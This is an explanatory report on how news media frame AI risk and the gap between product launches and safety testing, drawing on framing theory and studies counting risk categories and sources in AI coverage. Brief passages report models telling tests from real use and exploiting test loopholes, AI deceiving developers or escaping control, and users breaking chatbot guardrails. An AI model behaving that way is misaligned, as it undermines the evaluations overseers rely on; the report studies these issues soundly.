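# How news media report AI risk and the pace of product launches relative to safety research

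## What framing means and what the safety gap could refer to

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) includes reporting on AI systems, the companies that build them and the dangers that researchers attribute to them. In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen counted the articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. They found few before 2016, a peak in 2019, a decline, and a sharp surge in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Much of the coverage now concerns both companies releasing one product after another and people warning that work on safety is not keeping up. Critics accuse journalists of promoting the industry, and also of frightening the public.

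### Basic terms

A chatbot is a program that answers a person in conversation. It is built around a model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers turn a model into a chatbot by adding content filters and a user interface. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds the most capable models.

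Deployment means putting an AI system into use. The public sees product launches, but a company can also deploy a model among its own staff. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. A launch date therefore marks when the public got a model, which may be well after employees began using it.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It can arise in training, because developers optimise a model for something they can measure, such as predicting the next word of a text. That target only partly matches their goal of a helpful and accurate assistant. Misuse is a different problem, in which a person uses a working system for fraud or an attack.

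In safety testing, a developer or an outsider checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. Testers may check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or look for requests that get round its safeguards. The developer reports the tests, the risks and the safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

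### Frames, agendas and accuracy

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. This promotes a particular reading of events through four functions, which are defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In his example from American foreign news during the cold war, journalists singled out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these functions, and a frame need not include all four.

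What a story leaves out is also part of its frame. Entman noted that before the 1991 war over Kuwait, American news offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was missing because no one in the political elite was arguing for it. The papers carried a real debate, but only between those two remedies. An AI story can likewise report two experts disputing whether a model needed two weeks of testing or six, and never mention the option of not releasing it.

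A framed story can still be accurate. In an experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead described that option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Both descriptions are correct. A reporter can likewise get every fact right and follow the usual rules of objectivity while giving readers only one way to understand the event. Entman argued that a few scattered opposing facts do not amount to a rival interpretation. Framing does not imply bad faith either. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007)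 treats it as a tool journalists need to fit a complicated issue into the space they have.

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen held that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from Cohen and tested it during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town into 15 categories. The emphasis that major news items gave to the main issues correlated with the voters' own judgements at 0.967,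 where 1 would be a perfect match. The figure is less decisive than it looks, since it rests on a handful of issues and treats the voters as one group. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove that the media had set the agenda.

A newspaper that prints an AI story every day may make AI seem important to its readers, whether the stories are favorable or alarming. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish whether we think about an issue from how we think about it.

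In practice, framing is harder to separate from information. Kahneman and Tversky kept the facts constant and changed only the wording. Journalists who frame an AI launch differently usually report different facts too, so any effect on readers could come from the information rather than the frame. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar object that communication research has stretched the concept so far that it overlaps with agenda-setting and persuasion and explains very little. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, keeps Entman's definition but complains that some published work on AI news presents lists of topics as frames. The complaint is fair, and it affects how much one can conclude from such studies. "Regulation" is a topic, while "Regulation is coming too late to restrain the companies" is a frame because it identifies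 a problem and a culprit and at least hints at a remedy. Counting the benefits and costs that articles mention, a common measure, also captures only a small part of what Entman meant by framing, and he warned against adding up positive and negative statements as if they all carried equal weight.

Complaints about hype and panic often combine separate criticisms. A critic may mean that there are too many AI stories, that the stories are wrong, or that they are correct but all slanted the same way. The word "hype" adds to the confusion because, as Vicsek and colleagues point out, some scholars use it only for enthusiastic promises and others include dystopian fears.

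### Four meanings of the safety gap

In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international survey, described a gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In July the United Nations (2026), presenting the first findings of its scientific panel on AI, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Such statements could cover at least four claims, about time, documents, resources and knowledge.

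The gap can be measured as the number of days testers had with a finished model before the company released it. Bengio and colleagues describe commercial pressure to shorten that period, because a company that holds a model back for further tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. This is a reason to expect short testing, but a reporter who wants to know how many days a particular company allowed needs schedules or testers who are willing to talk.

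The documents are easier to check. Anyone can compare a system card's publication date with the product's release date. In some places, this timing now has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the requirement applies to all frontier developers, not only the large ones. In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a safety and security report to the AI Office, a regulator, before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists this among the code's most notable commitments. A company can therefore report to officials on time without having published anything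 for the public.

A third version of the claim is about the staff, money and computing power that a company gives to safety. There is an economic reason to expect companies to give too little. Bengio and colleagues observe that many of the harms fall on people outside the company, so the company does not bear their full cost and has less reason to pay for preventing them. But the gap in this sense is a ratio, which makes it harder to report. If a company doubles its safety staff but triples everything else, the gap still widens, and the company holds most of the figures needed to measure it.

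The gap in knowledge would remain even if a company had an extra year and an unlimited budget. Researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, explain why a model produces a particular output, or give the quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said in the UN announcement that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

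These claims can all be true, and competition may lie behind several of them, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A developer may test a model for months and still publish the system card late because the writing was slow. Long testing can also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Running the same tests for another month would not have exposed the difference. Better science would not produce the missing documents, either. Bengio and colleagues treat the two problems separately, and state that developers would still hold critical information that outsiders lack even if researchers closed the scientific gaps.

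In 2025, two of these measures moved in opposite directions. Twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models, so the industry improved by the first measure. But reliable testing before release became harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A journalist could have accurately reported that the gap was narrowing or widening, depending on the measure.

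### One launch, four opening sentences

In an invented case, a company called Orrin Labs releases a chatbot, Tansy, on a Monday. A rival had released a similar product the Tuesday before. Orrin had promised to publish a system card at launch but publishes it three weeks later. The card shows that outside testers had the model for eight weeks and could not tell whether it had recognised some of their tests as tests. Four reporters write about the launch on the Monday, before the card is out.

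The first writes a product story: "Orrin Labs on Monday released Tansy, a free chatbot that can plan a holiday, check a tax return and write working software." In this framing, the problem is tedious work and the remedy is Tansy. Readers do not learn that the system card is missing, or whether anyone outside the company has confirmed that Tansy can do these things.

"Orrin Labs launched Tansy on Monday, six days after its main rival, in the latest round of the contest to dominate AI." This is the race story, which attributes everything to competition. It leaves out the people who will use the chatbot and any evidence that the rival affected the launch date, which managers may have fixed months earlier. Many readers will infer that Orrin Labs hurried its tests, though the sentence contains no information about them.

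An accountability story might begin, "Orrin Labs released its Tansy chatbot on Monday without the safety report it had promised to publish at launch." This version has a broken promise, a party to blame and an obvious remedy. The release may also raise a legal question in California, depending on what the company had put on its website by that day. But the reporter has established only a gap in documents. The story leaves out what the chatbot is good for and the eight weeks of testing, which the reporter may have had no way to know about on Monday.

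A reporter writing the existential-risk story writes, "Orrin Labs on Monday released Tansy, the latest in a line of ever more capable AI systems that some scientists fear could one day escape human control." The safety gap in this version is the gap in knowledge, and the late system card hardly matters to it. The sentence omits whether Tansy itself can do anything dangerous, what harm an ordinary chatbot can do today, and that some scientists think the fear is misplaced.

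All four sentences are true, whereas "Orrin Labs released an untested chatbot" would be false even if someone defended it as a choice of framing. None of the four reporters mentions resources, which is unsurprising because they couldn't learn from Monday's events what Orrin Labs spends on safety.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on the press can follow a frame from the newsroom to the reader. In *News framing*, de Vreese calls the two ends of that process frame-building and frame-setting. Counts of news text can show what journalists emphasise and how often, but not whether they are right. Studies of quoted sources show whose interpretations get into print. To explain these choices, researchers have to look at newsrooms' deadlines, access to companies and money. They can test a story's accuracy by comparing it with the document it describes. Investigative reporting can reveal what companies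 do not publish, including how long the tests lasted and who had the staff and computing power, but it depends on sources with their own reasons to speak. A close study of a single episode, such as the extinction warnings of September 2026, can follow competing frames day by day but cannot show how typical they are. Only research on audiences can show how readers interpret the coverage, because, as Entman cautioned, finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone's thinking.

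## Which AI risks the news covers

In the largest counts, about four in ten articles on AI mention some harm, mostly job losses, inequality, fraud and disinformation. Extinction and loss of control come up in a few articles per hundred. These counts help test critics' claims that journalists spread panic about AI or ignore its dangers, but the exact percentages deserve caution because software did most of the sorting and most of the samples end in 2024. In August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still described the large-scale study of AI discourse as "relatively small".

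### From web addresses to risk categories

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, made the most detailed count of risks. They studied English-language online articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, covering January 2022 to October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news worldwide, for 40 keywords such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", and got 921,057 web addresses. To remove press releases and news aggregators, they kept only the 178,172 addresses from a curated list of news outlets. They then used a program to download the articles, which retrieved the text of 31,252.

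The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for the next three steps. It first identified 20,935 articles that described any effect of an AI system, good or bad, on people, organisations or society. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. Finally, it assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. An article that describes several harms can count in several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

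People checked samples of this work. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software misses cases or includes wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 0.82 at spotting articles with an effect and 0.90 at sorting harms into categories. The researchers also read summaries of 50 articles and judged 48 of the summaries sound.

In the table below, the US column gives the shares that Allaham and colleagues report. The other two columns come from adding up their counts for the six countries.

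| Risk category | US articles that report harm | Articles that report harm, six countries | All articles retrieved, six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.1% | 14.3% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 33.1% | 13.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 20.1% | 8.0% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% | 19.1% | 7.6% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
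| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

The smallest category covers over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency. Examples include doctors who accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, and people whose relationships suffer because they turn to a machine instead. The sample ends in October 2024, so it excludes any later coverage of people's attachment to chatbots.

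Experts and journalists rank the risks somewhat differently. Misinformation ranked last among the seven categories in the documents behind the MIT repository, but fifth in the news. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists emphasize harms with tangible effects on society, whereas researchers often focus on technical failures.

### Shares of harm and shares of coverage

The American figure for system safety, 20 percent, is a share of the articles that report harm, not of all articles about AI. Across the six countries, 2,366 articles mentioned a system-safety risk, or 7.6 percent of the 31,252 that the researchers retrieved.

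The 7.6 percent estimate is probably low. It assumes that the articles GPT-4o set aside contained no such risk, but some probably did. In a random sample of 300 articles, human readers found an effect of AI in 77 percent, while GPT-4o found one in only 67 percent of the full set. If GPT-4o missed that many, and the missed articles resemble the ones it kept, the share rises to about 8.7 percent. The keywords also included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the 31,252 articles had little to do with AI, and removing them would raise the share a little further. Even with both corrections, the share would be well below 20 percent.

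By the same arithmetic, about 40 percent of all articles in the sample reported some harm, 27 percent described only benefits, and 33 percent described no effect. These proportions are close to those in a much older study, *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), in which trained coders read 399 articles from five US newspapers, dating from 2009 to September 2018. They found at least one risk in 47.6 percent of the articles, only benefits in 24 percent, and neither in 29 percent.

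The two teams used different newspapers, keywords and methods, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the mix of good and bad news about AI changed less than one might expect while the amount of coverage multiplied after ChatGPT. It is also evidence against the simple claims that the press spreads only hype or is in a panic, since 40 percent of AI articles mention harm and a press in a panic would probably mention it in more. But the method counts any mention of harm, even in an article that praises a product for twenty paragraphs and concedes in the last one that it sometimes makes things up.

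### What "system safety" includes

In the MIT classification, the system-safety category includes misalignment, dangerous capabilities, unreliable performance, decisions nobody can explain, and the possible rights of AI systems. It therefore covers both a chatbot that gets dates wrong and a system that deceives its developers. Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the whole category, so misalignment's exact share is unknown, though it is smaller than the category's.

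Left- and right-leaning US outlets, as classified by the news-rating website Media Bias/Fact Check, also covered this risk differently. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about systems that work badly, such as a ChatGPT whose "crude guardrails" users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could wipe out humanity or escape its control. They also differed on discrimination, which featured in 36.1 percent of the right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 24.9 percent of the left-leaning ones'. Right-leaning outlets' examples included Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of color and the suspicion that chatbots slant their answers against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets' examples included mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match.

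The researchers illustrate these contrasts with quotations and do not count how often each meaning occurs. The right-leaning group is small. It supplied 5.8 percent of the US articles, and more than nine-tenths of those came from five sites, led by the conservative blog Hot Air and the media-criticism site NewsBusters. Forbes and Fortune account for about four-fifths of the group rated "right-center", in which 40.2 percent of harm articles dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm, against 25.7 percent in the right-leaning group. Some of the apparent political difference may simply be a difference between commentary and business reporting.

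In these figures, the safety gap falls mostly under socioeconomic and environmental harm rather than system safety. The MIT classification puts races between developers there, and these races raise the risk that developers release unsafe systems. The category is the largest in the news, but it also includes job losses, inequality, weak regulation and the energy use of data centres, and the published totals do not separate rushed releases from these other topics.

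Some stories about the gap would not enter the count. Of the four opening sentences about the invented chatbot Tansy, the product story reports no harm, so the software would exclude it. The race story might count as socioeconomic harm, though it mentions nobody whom the race has hurt. The accountability story could also be excluded, because Allaham and colleagues defined an impact as an effect of an AI system, and a company's failure to publish a system card is not one. Only the existential-risk story clearly belongs in the count. Even weekly articles about late system cards could therefore leave a newspaper's coverage almost invisible in these percentages.

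### Articles behind paywalls

The download program failed on 82.5 percent of the addresses that had passed the filter, because the pages had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up. The remaining articles came disproportionately from outlets that anyone can read. Forbes supplied more US articles than any other outlet, and *The Guardian* supplied 38 percent of the British ones. Neither *The Wall Street Journal* nor the *Financial Times* is among the main sources that the researchers list.

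Leaving out newspapers that charge readers could bias the results in either direction. These newspapers can better afford months of reporting on AI companies, so their absence may lower the share of articles about safety failures. But they also print a lot of market news, and leaving that out would raise the share. Old web pages disappear more often than new ones, which probably tilts the sample towards 2024. The bias towards free articles is tolerable for some purposes because, as Allaham and colleagues point out, free articles may reach more people.

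*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives a separate count for *The Wall Street Journal*, one of the big subscription newspapers. Articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, or about one article in 13, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. These are shares of everything the Journal published, not just its AI coverage, so the 7.70 percent cannot be compared with the 7.6 percent for system safety. The count also covers a broader set of risks, because the study was designed to test whether share prices reflect them.

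Missing articles weaken the comparisons between countries most. South Africa had the highest share for socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 44.6 percent, and Israel had the highest for system safety, at 21.4 percent, but these differences are largely between individual newspapers. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of Israel's 266.

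### How often existential risk comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) repeated the earlier analysis for 27 countries, using the same database, the same period and nearly the same keywords, and made existential risk a separate category. Of the 42,853 articles retrieved, 16,312 reported harm.

Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6 percent of the harm articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent. Cognitive risks such as emotional harm and over-reliance appeared in 14.2 percent, unsafe content in 8.3 percent, existential risk in 7.2 percent and environmental risk in 1.9 percent. The existential category includes misalignment and loss of control as well as extinction. It covers about 1,180 articles, or roughly 2.8 percent of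 all articles retrieved, again assuming that none of the discarded articles mentioned existential risk.

GPT-4o did worse on this task. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o matched them with an F1 score of only 0.60. The team therefore reported only the six of its twelve categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70 percent of the cases. Existential risk ranks fifth among those six, but its rank among all twelve is unknown. The omitted categories include AI governance and the operational failures of AI systems, the two most closely related to the gap between product launches and safety research.

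Some of the categories that survived still had a precision in the low to mid sixties, meaning that more than a third of their items did not belong there. Wrong inclusions and missed cases partly offset each other. If the software found 70 percent of the existential-risk items and 65 percent of its existential-risk labels were correct, the true number would be 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or 93 percent, of the reported one. If it found 95 percent of them, the true number would be about two-thirds of the reported one. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to be much larger for existential risk to be a major part of the coverage.

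Its share of harm articles was 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, and was lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent). In Oceania, it reached 23.1 percent in right-leaning outlets, but the researchers note that such outlets are barely present in that part of the sample, and three articles out of 13 would produce the same percentage.

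The 27-country study should not count as independent confirmation of the six-country one. The same team did both studies, using the same database and software to cover the same period, so the two must share many articles.

British headlines from early 2023 look far more alarming. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines about AI and chatbots from January to May of that year, as the monthly number rose from 38 to 195. They classed 37 percent as "impending danger" and 26 percent as explanation. Another 13 percent described useful things AI could do, and 11 percent described its errors and failures. They saw a tendency to sensationalism and little difference between left-wing and right-wing papers.

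This 37 percent differs from the 2.8 percent in several ways. "Impending danger" is a much wider category, which includes both "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Editors also write headlines to catch attention, so a headline may be more frightening than its article. The period was unusual too, because in those months AI researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. British headlines from early 2023 therefore give some support to the charge of panic, but the text of articles over a longer period gives much less.

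Existential risk can still be important in the news despite its low share. The 1,180 articles average about 35 a month, and a front-page warning counts the same as a passing remark. The subject is also not new. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI, as well as hope for its use in health care.

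Coverage of extinction has tended to lack detail. Chuan and colleagues rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it raised. Articles were fairly concrete about misuse, job losses and privacy, but vague about threats to human existence, runaway AI and unforeseeable dangers. Those articles were published before 2019, and the larger, automated studies did not measure specificity. Detail matters because a reader can do little with a warning that does not explain how the disaster would happen.

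### How much of the news is about business

In South Korea, at least, the largest topics in news about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) were commercial, which a ranking of risks alone would not show. For *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI, published from January 2023 to June 2024 by 115 outlets on Naver, the country's leading internet portal. They split the articles into 1.78 million sentences and used software to group the sentences by meaning.

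The six largest groups dealt with AI adoption by companies, robots, new products such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, corporate profits, and investing in shares. None was about a danger, but together they hold only 11.6 percent of the sentences, so risk could still feature widely in the smaller groups. American newspapers also leaned toward business before ChatGPT. Business and the economy was the main topic in about 35 percent of the articles that Chuan and colleagues read, ahead of science and technology.

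To find out which risks the Korean articles came closest to, Kim and Jung took definitions of 22 risks from a study of government guidelines. They converted each definition, and the text of each topic, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

Here A is the vector for a risk and B the vector for a topic. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cybersecurity scored highest at 0.576, followed by misuse (0.558), disruption of industries (0.518), governance (0.510) and hallucination, the production of false or nonsensical output (0.508). Of these, only hallucination was also among the five risks that the Korean government stressed most in its guidelines.

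These scores measure resemblance, so a score of 0.576 does not mean that 57.6 percent of articles discussed cybersecurity. A topic full of advertisements for security software might score as high as one about hacking. The gaps between the leading risks are also small. Extinction is missing from the ranking because it was not among the 22 definitions. The closest definition is governance, which includes problems with human control over how AI behaves. The paper's title describes a move from innovation to risk, but Kim and Jung did not measure how the risk scores changed over time.

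### A darker tone and a more hopeful future

Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, studied the mood of coverage instead of its subject matter. The sample was 14,752 articles from 14 US outlets, all containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". A program scored each article's tone by comparing its words with lists of positive and negative ones. To measure each article's view of the future, it used separate lists of words that express good and bad expectations. Paluch converted the percentage of words on each of these two lists into a standard score, which shows how far an article is from the average, and subtracted the bad score from the good one.

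Tone became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while the view of the future became more hopeful by 0.026. Paluch had predicted that both would rise. The two results are compatible, since a journalist can write negatively about current lawsuits and layoffs and still expect AI to cure diseases. Paluch suggests that AI has changed from a novelty into a matter of regulation and responsibility, while promises about its future have continued. Centrist outlets accounted for most of the increase in hopefulness.

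Both changes are small. Over the seven years, tone fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which few readers would notice. If scores follow a bell curve, an article of average tone at the start of 2018 would be more positive than just under 60 percent of the articles at the end of 2024.

Word lists can also misjudge tone. "Testers found no sign of the dangerous behavior that critics feared" is good news, but "dangerous" and "feared" would probably make it score as bad. Paluch's search phrase also misses articles that mention only ChatGPT or chatbots, terms that reporters have probably used more often since 2022. Paluch acknowledges this, and also that the trends could reflect a change of subject. If newspapers ran more articles about lawsuits, the average tone would fall even if nobody wrote more harshly about AI itself.

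The academic samples contain almost nothing from 2025 or 2026 apart from the *Wall Street Journal* series. CARMA, a commercial media-monitoring firm whose customers are companies worried about their reputations, has figures for those years. According to its report *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), 57 percent of 12,000 articles from 2025 were positive. In the first half of 2026, the positive share was 47 percent and the negative share rose from 13 to 28 percent, according to CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), which covered 6,006 articles. AI operating beyond human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, before cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it. The shift in tone fits the long decline that Paluch measured, but CARMA also went from 37 national markets to 45 between the two reports, so some of the change may come from the new mix of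 countries.

### What the counts leave out about launches

Paluch also tested whether three OpenAI releases changed the coverage: GPT-1 in June 2018, GPT-3 in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The test compared the 30 days before each release with the 30 days after. Across all outlets, the view of the future did not change reliably around any of the releases, and tone changed only after GPT-3, when it began to fall.

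GPT-3 probably did not make the coverage more negative, since, as Paluch notes, it circulated mainly among specialists at first. The 30 days after its release fell during the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted sales of facial recognition to the police. Any of this could have made articles that mentioned artificial intelligence more negative. Around the release of ChatGPT, tone began to improve in left-leaning and centrist outlets and to worsen in right-leaning ones. CARMA found that positive coverage in 2025 rose sharply around model launches and fell between them.

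These findings concern the mood of coverage, and none of the studies records whether launch stories mention safety testing. Sanchis comes closest, putting safety research at 3 percent of the coverage of AI governance in early 2026, but does not report launch stories separately. A study of launch coverage would take the articles from the week of each release and record whether they mention any tests, who ran them, how long the testers had, and whether the system card was out. Without such a count, the complaint that reporters forget about safety on launch day rests on individual examples.

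## Who is quoted in AI news

Few reporters can test a new AI model for dangerous abilities themselves, so their stories depend heavily on the people they interview. Critics have long complained that most of those people work for the companies that make AI. British figures from 2018 partly support this complaint, and later counts of sources in other countries conflict. The categories in these counts also fit safety researchers less well than sales directors, because a safety researcher may work for an AI company and still warn about its products.

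### The industry-led debate

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard for the Reuters Institute, the University of Oxford's journalism research centre, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. It concluded that most articles followed the concerns of industry, that industry supplied more sources than any other group, and that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. According to the accompanying press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

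The press release also gives industry as the source for 33 percent of articles. A follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), describes the same figure as 33 percent of unique sources, compared with 17 percent for academics. These measures differ because one article can quote several people. A third of sources is also well short of a majority, so the case that industry led the British debate is stronger for the choice of subjects than for the choice of people quoted.

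Nielsen later defended the claim in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, citing research from elsewhere. Researchers in Canada had found very few critical voices in the country's established media, and a review of 30 published studies had found largely positive evaluations of AI and a focus on economics. Nielsen acknowledged that these studies generally predate the boom in generative AI.

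Academics who appear in the news are not always independent of the AI industry. For the follow-up, Brennen and colleagues used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI scholars with academic email addresses in Britain and another 150 in the United States, then searched for their names in 114 news outlets, going back to 1980. Only 49 of the 300 scholars, or 16 percent, had ties to industry, but they received 64.8 percent of the news mentions, compared with 18.3 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 never appeared in the news.

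On average, the British scholars with industry ties got about eight times as many mentions as their colleagues without such ties, and the American ones about eleven times as many. Adjusting for citations, field, gender and career length raised the ratios to 34.6 and 20.6 respectively, but with large uncertainty. The cause is unclear. Company press offices may bring their researchers to journalists' attention, or companies may hire academics who are already famous. A few celebrities also dominate the totals, with 12 people receiving 64.1 percent of all mentions. Not every mention is a quotation, so an article about a professor's new job at Google would count. Still, a university title was clearly a poor sign that a scholar was independent of industry.

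### Sources and tone in three American newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking whether a source had a stake in the particular AI product under discussion. An invested source may work for a company or a university. A professor who has spent five years building a system to read X-rays is invested in it, emotionally and perhaps financially, even if it is not yet on sale.

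Their detailed analysis covers 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022: 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. Each dealt with AI in its title or first paragraph. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT launched, so it doesn't cover these newspapers' reporting on today's chatbots. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand on 40 variables. When tested on some of the articles, their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

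The main variable was benefit or cost framing, meaning whether an article mainly stresses what is good or what is bad about AI. The coders counted possible benefits and costs as well as actual ones, unless the article called an outcome unlikely. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The rest stressed neither. The balance varied greatly with the people cited:

| Sources cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
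|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| Someone from a company | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Expert from outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Politician or government official | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Activist | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The last five rows overlap because an article can cite several kinds of people. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from a company. Only eight cited an activist, and seven of those mainly stressed the drawbacks of AI. The former employees included Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in a dispute over its use of AI.

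### Why product stories complicate the result

The type of story may determine both the sources and the tone, so the fall from 71 to 46 to 12 percent may not be the effect of invested sources on journalists. A reporter who writes about a new tool for radiologists will naturally interview the people who built it, and will describe what it does well because that is why it is news. If the story is about a wrongful arrest, the reporter will start with the person the police arrested.

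Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that 70 percent of 100 product stories and 20 percent of 100 controversy stories are favourable, whoever the reporters quote. If 80 of the product stories and 20 of the controversy stories cite only invested sources, then 60 of the 100 stories with only invested sources will be favourable (0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), compared with 30 of the other 100 (0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 80). The gap is 30 percentage points, although the sources had no influence on the tone.

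An article's tone could also affect who is quoted, if companies decline to comment on articles they expect to be hostile. The 41 articles without an invested source also include those that cite nobody. The sample contained opinion pieces, including one by Gebru and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, and a columnist can criticize an AI product without interviewing the people who make it.

Tone also varied by newspaper, with benefits dominating in 58 percent of the *Journal*'s articles, 38 percent of the *Times*'s and 29 percent of the *Post*'s. A business newspaper may both interview more executives and view new products more favourably, but this cannot explain the whole pattern. If tone depended only on the newspaper, any mix of articles from the three would have a share between 29 and 58 percent, apart from chance variation. The actual shares were 71 percent for articles with only invested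 sources and 12 percent for articles with none. The type of story may still explain the pattern, since Vicsek and colleagues did not adjust these percentages for it.

Reporters who cite only invested sources, such as a product's makers, can still write critically about it. Among articles that cited only such sources, 38 percent in the *Times* mainly stressed costs, compared with 7 percent in the *Journal*. The researchers read the critical articles closely and found that the journalists had added their own negative opinions. There were only 11 such articles across the three newspapers, so the exact percentages mean little.

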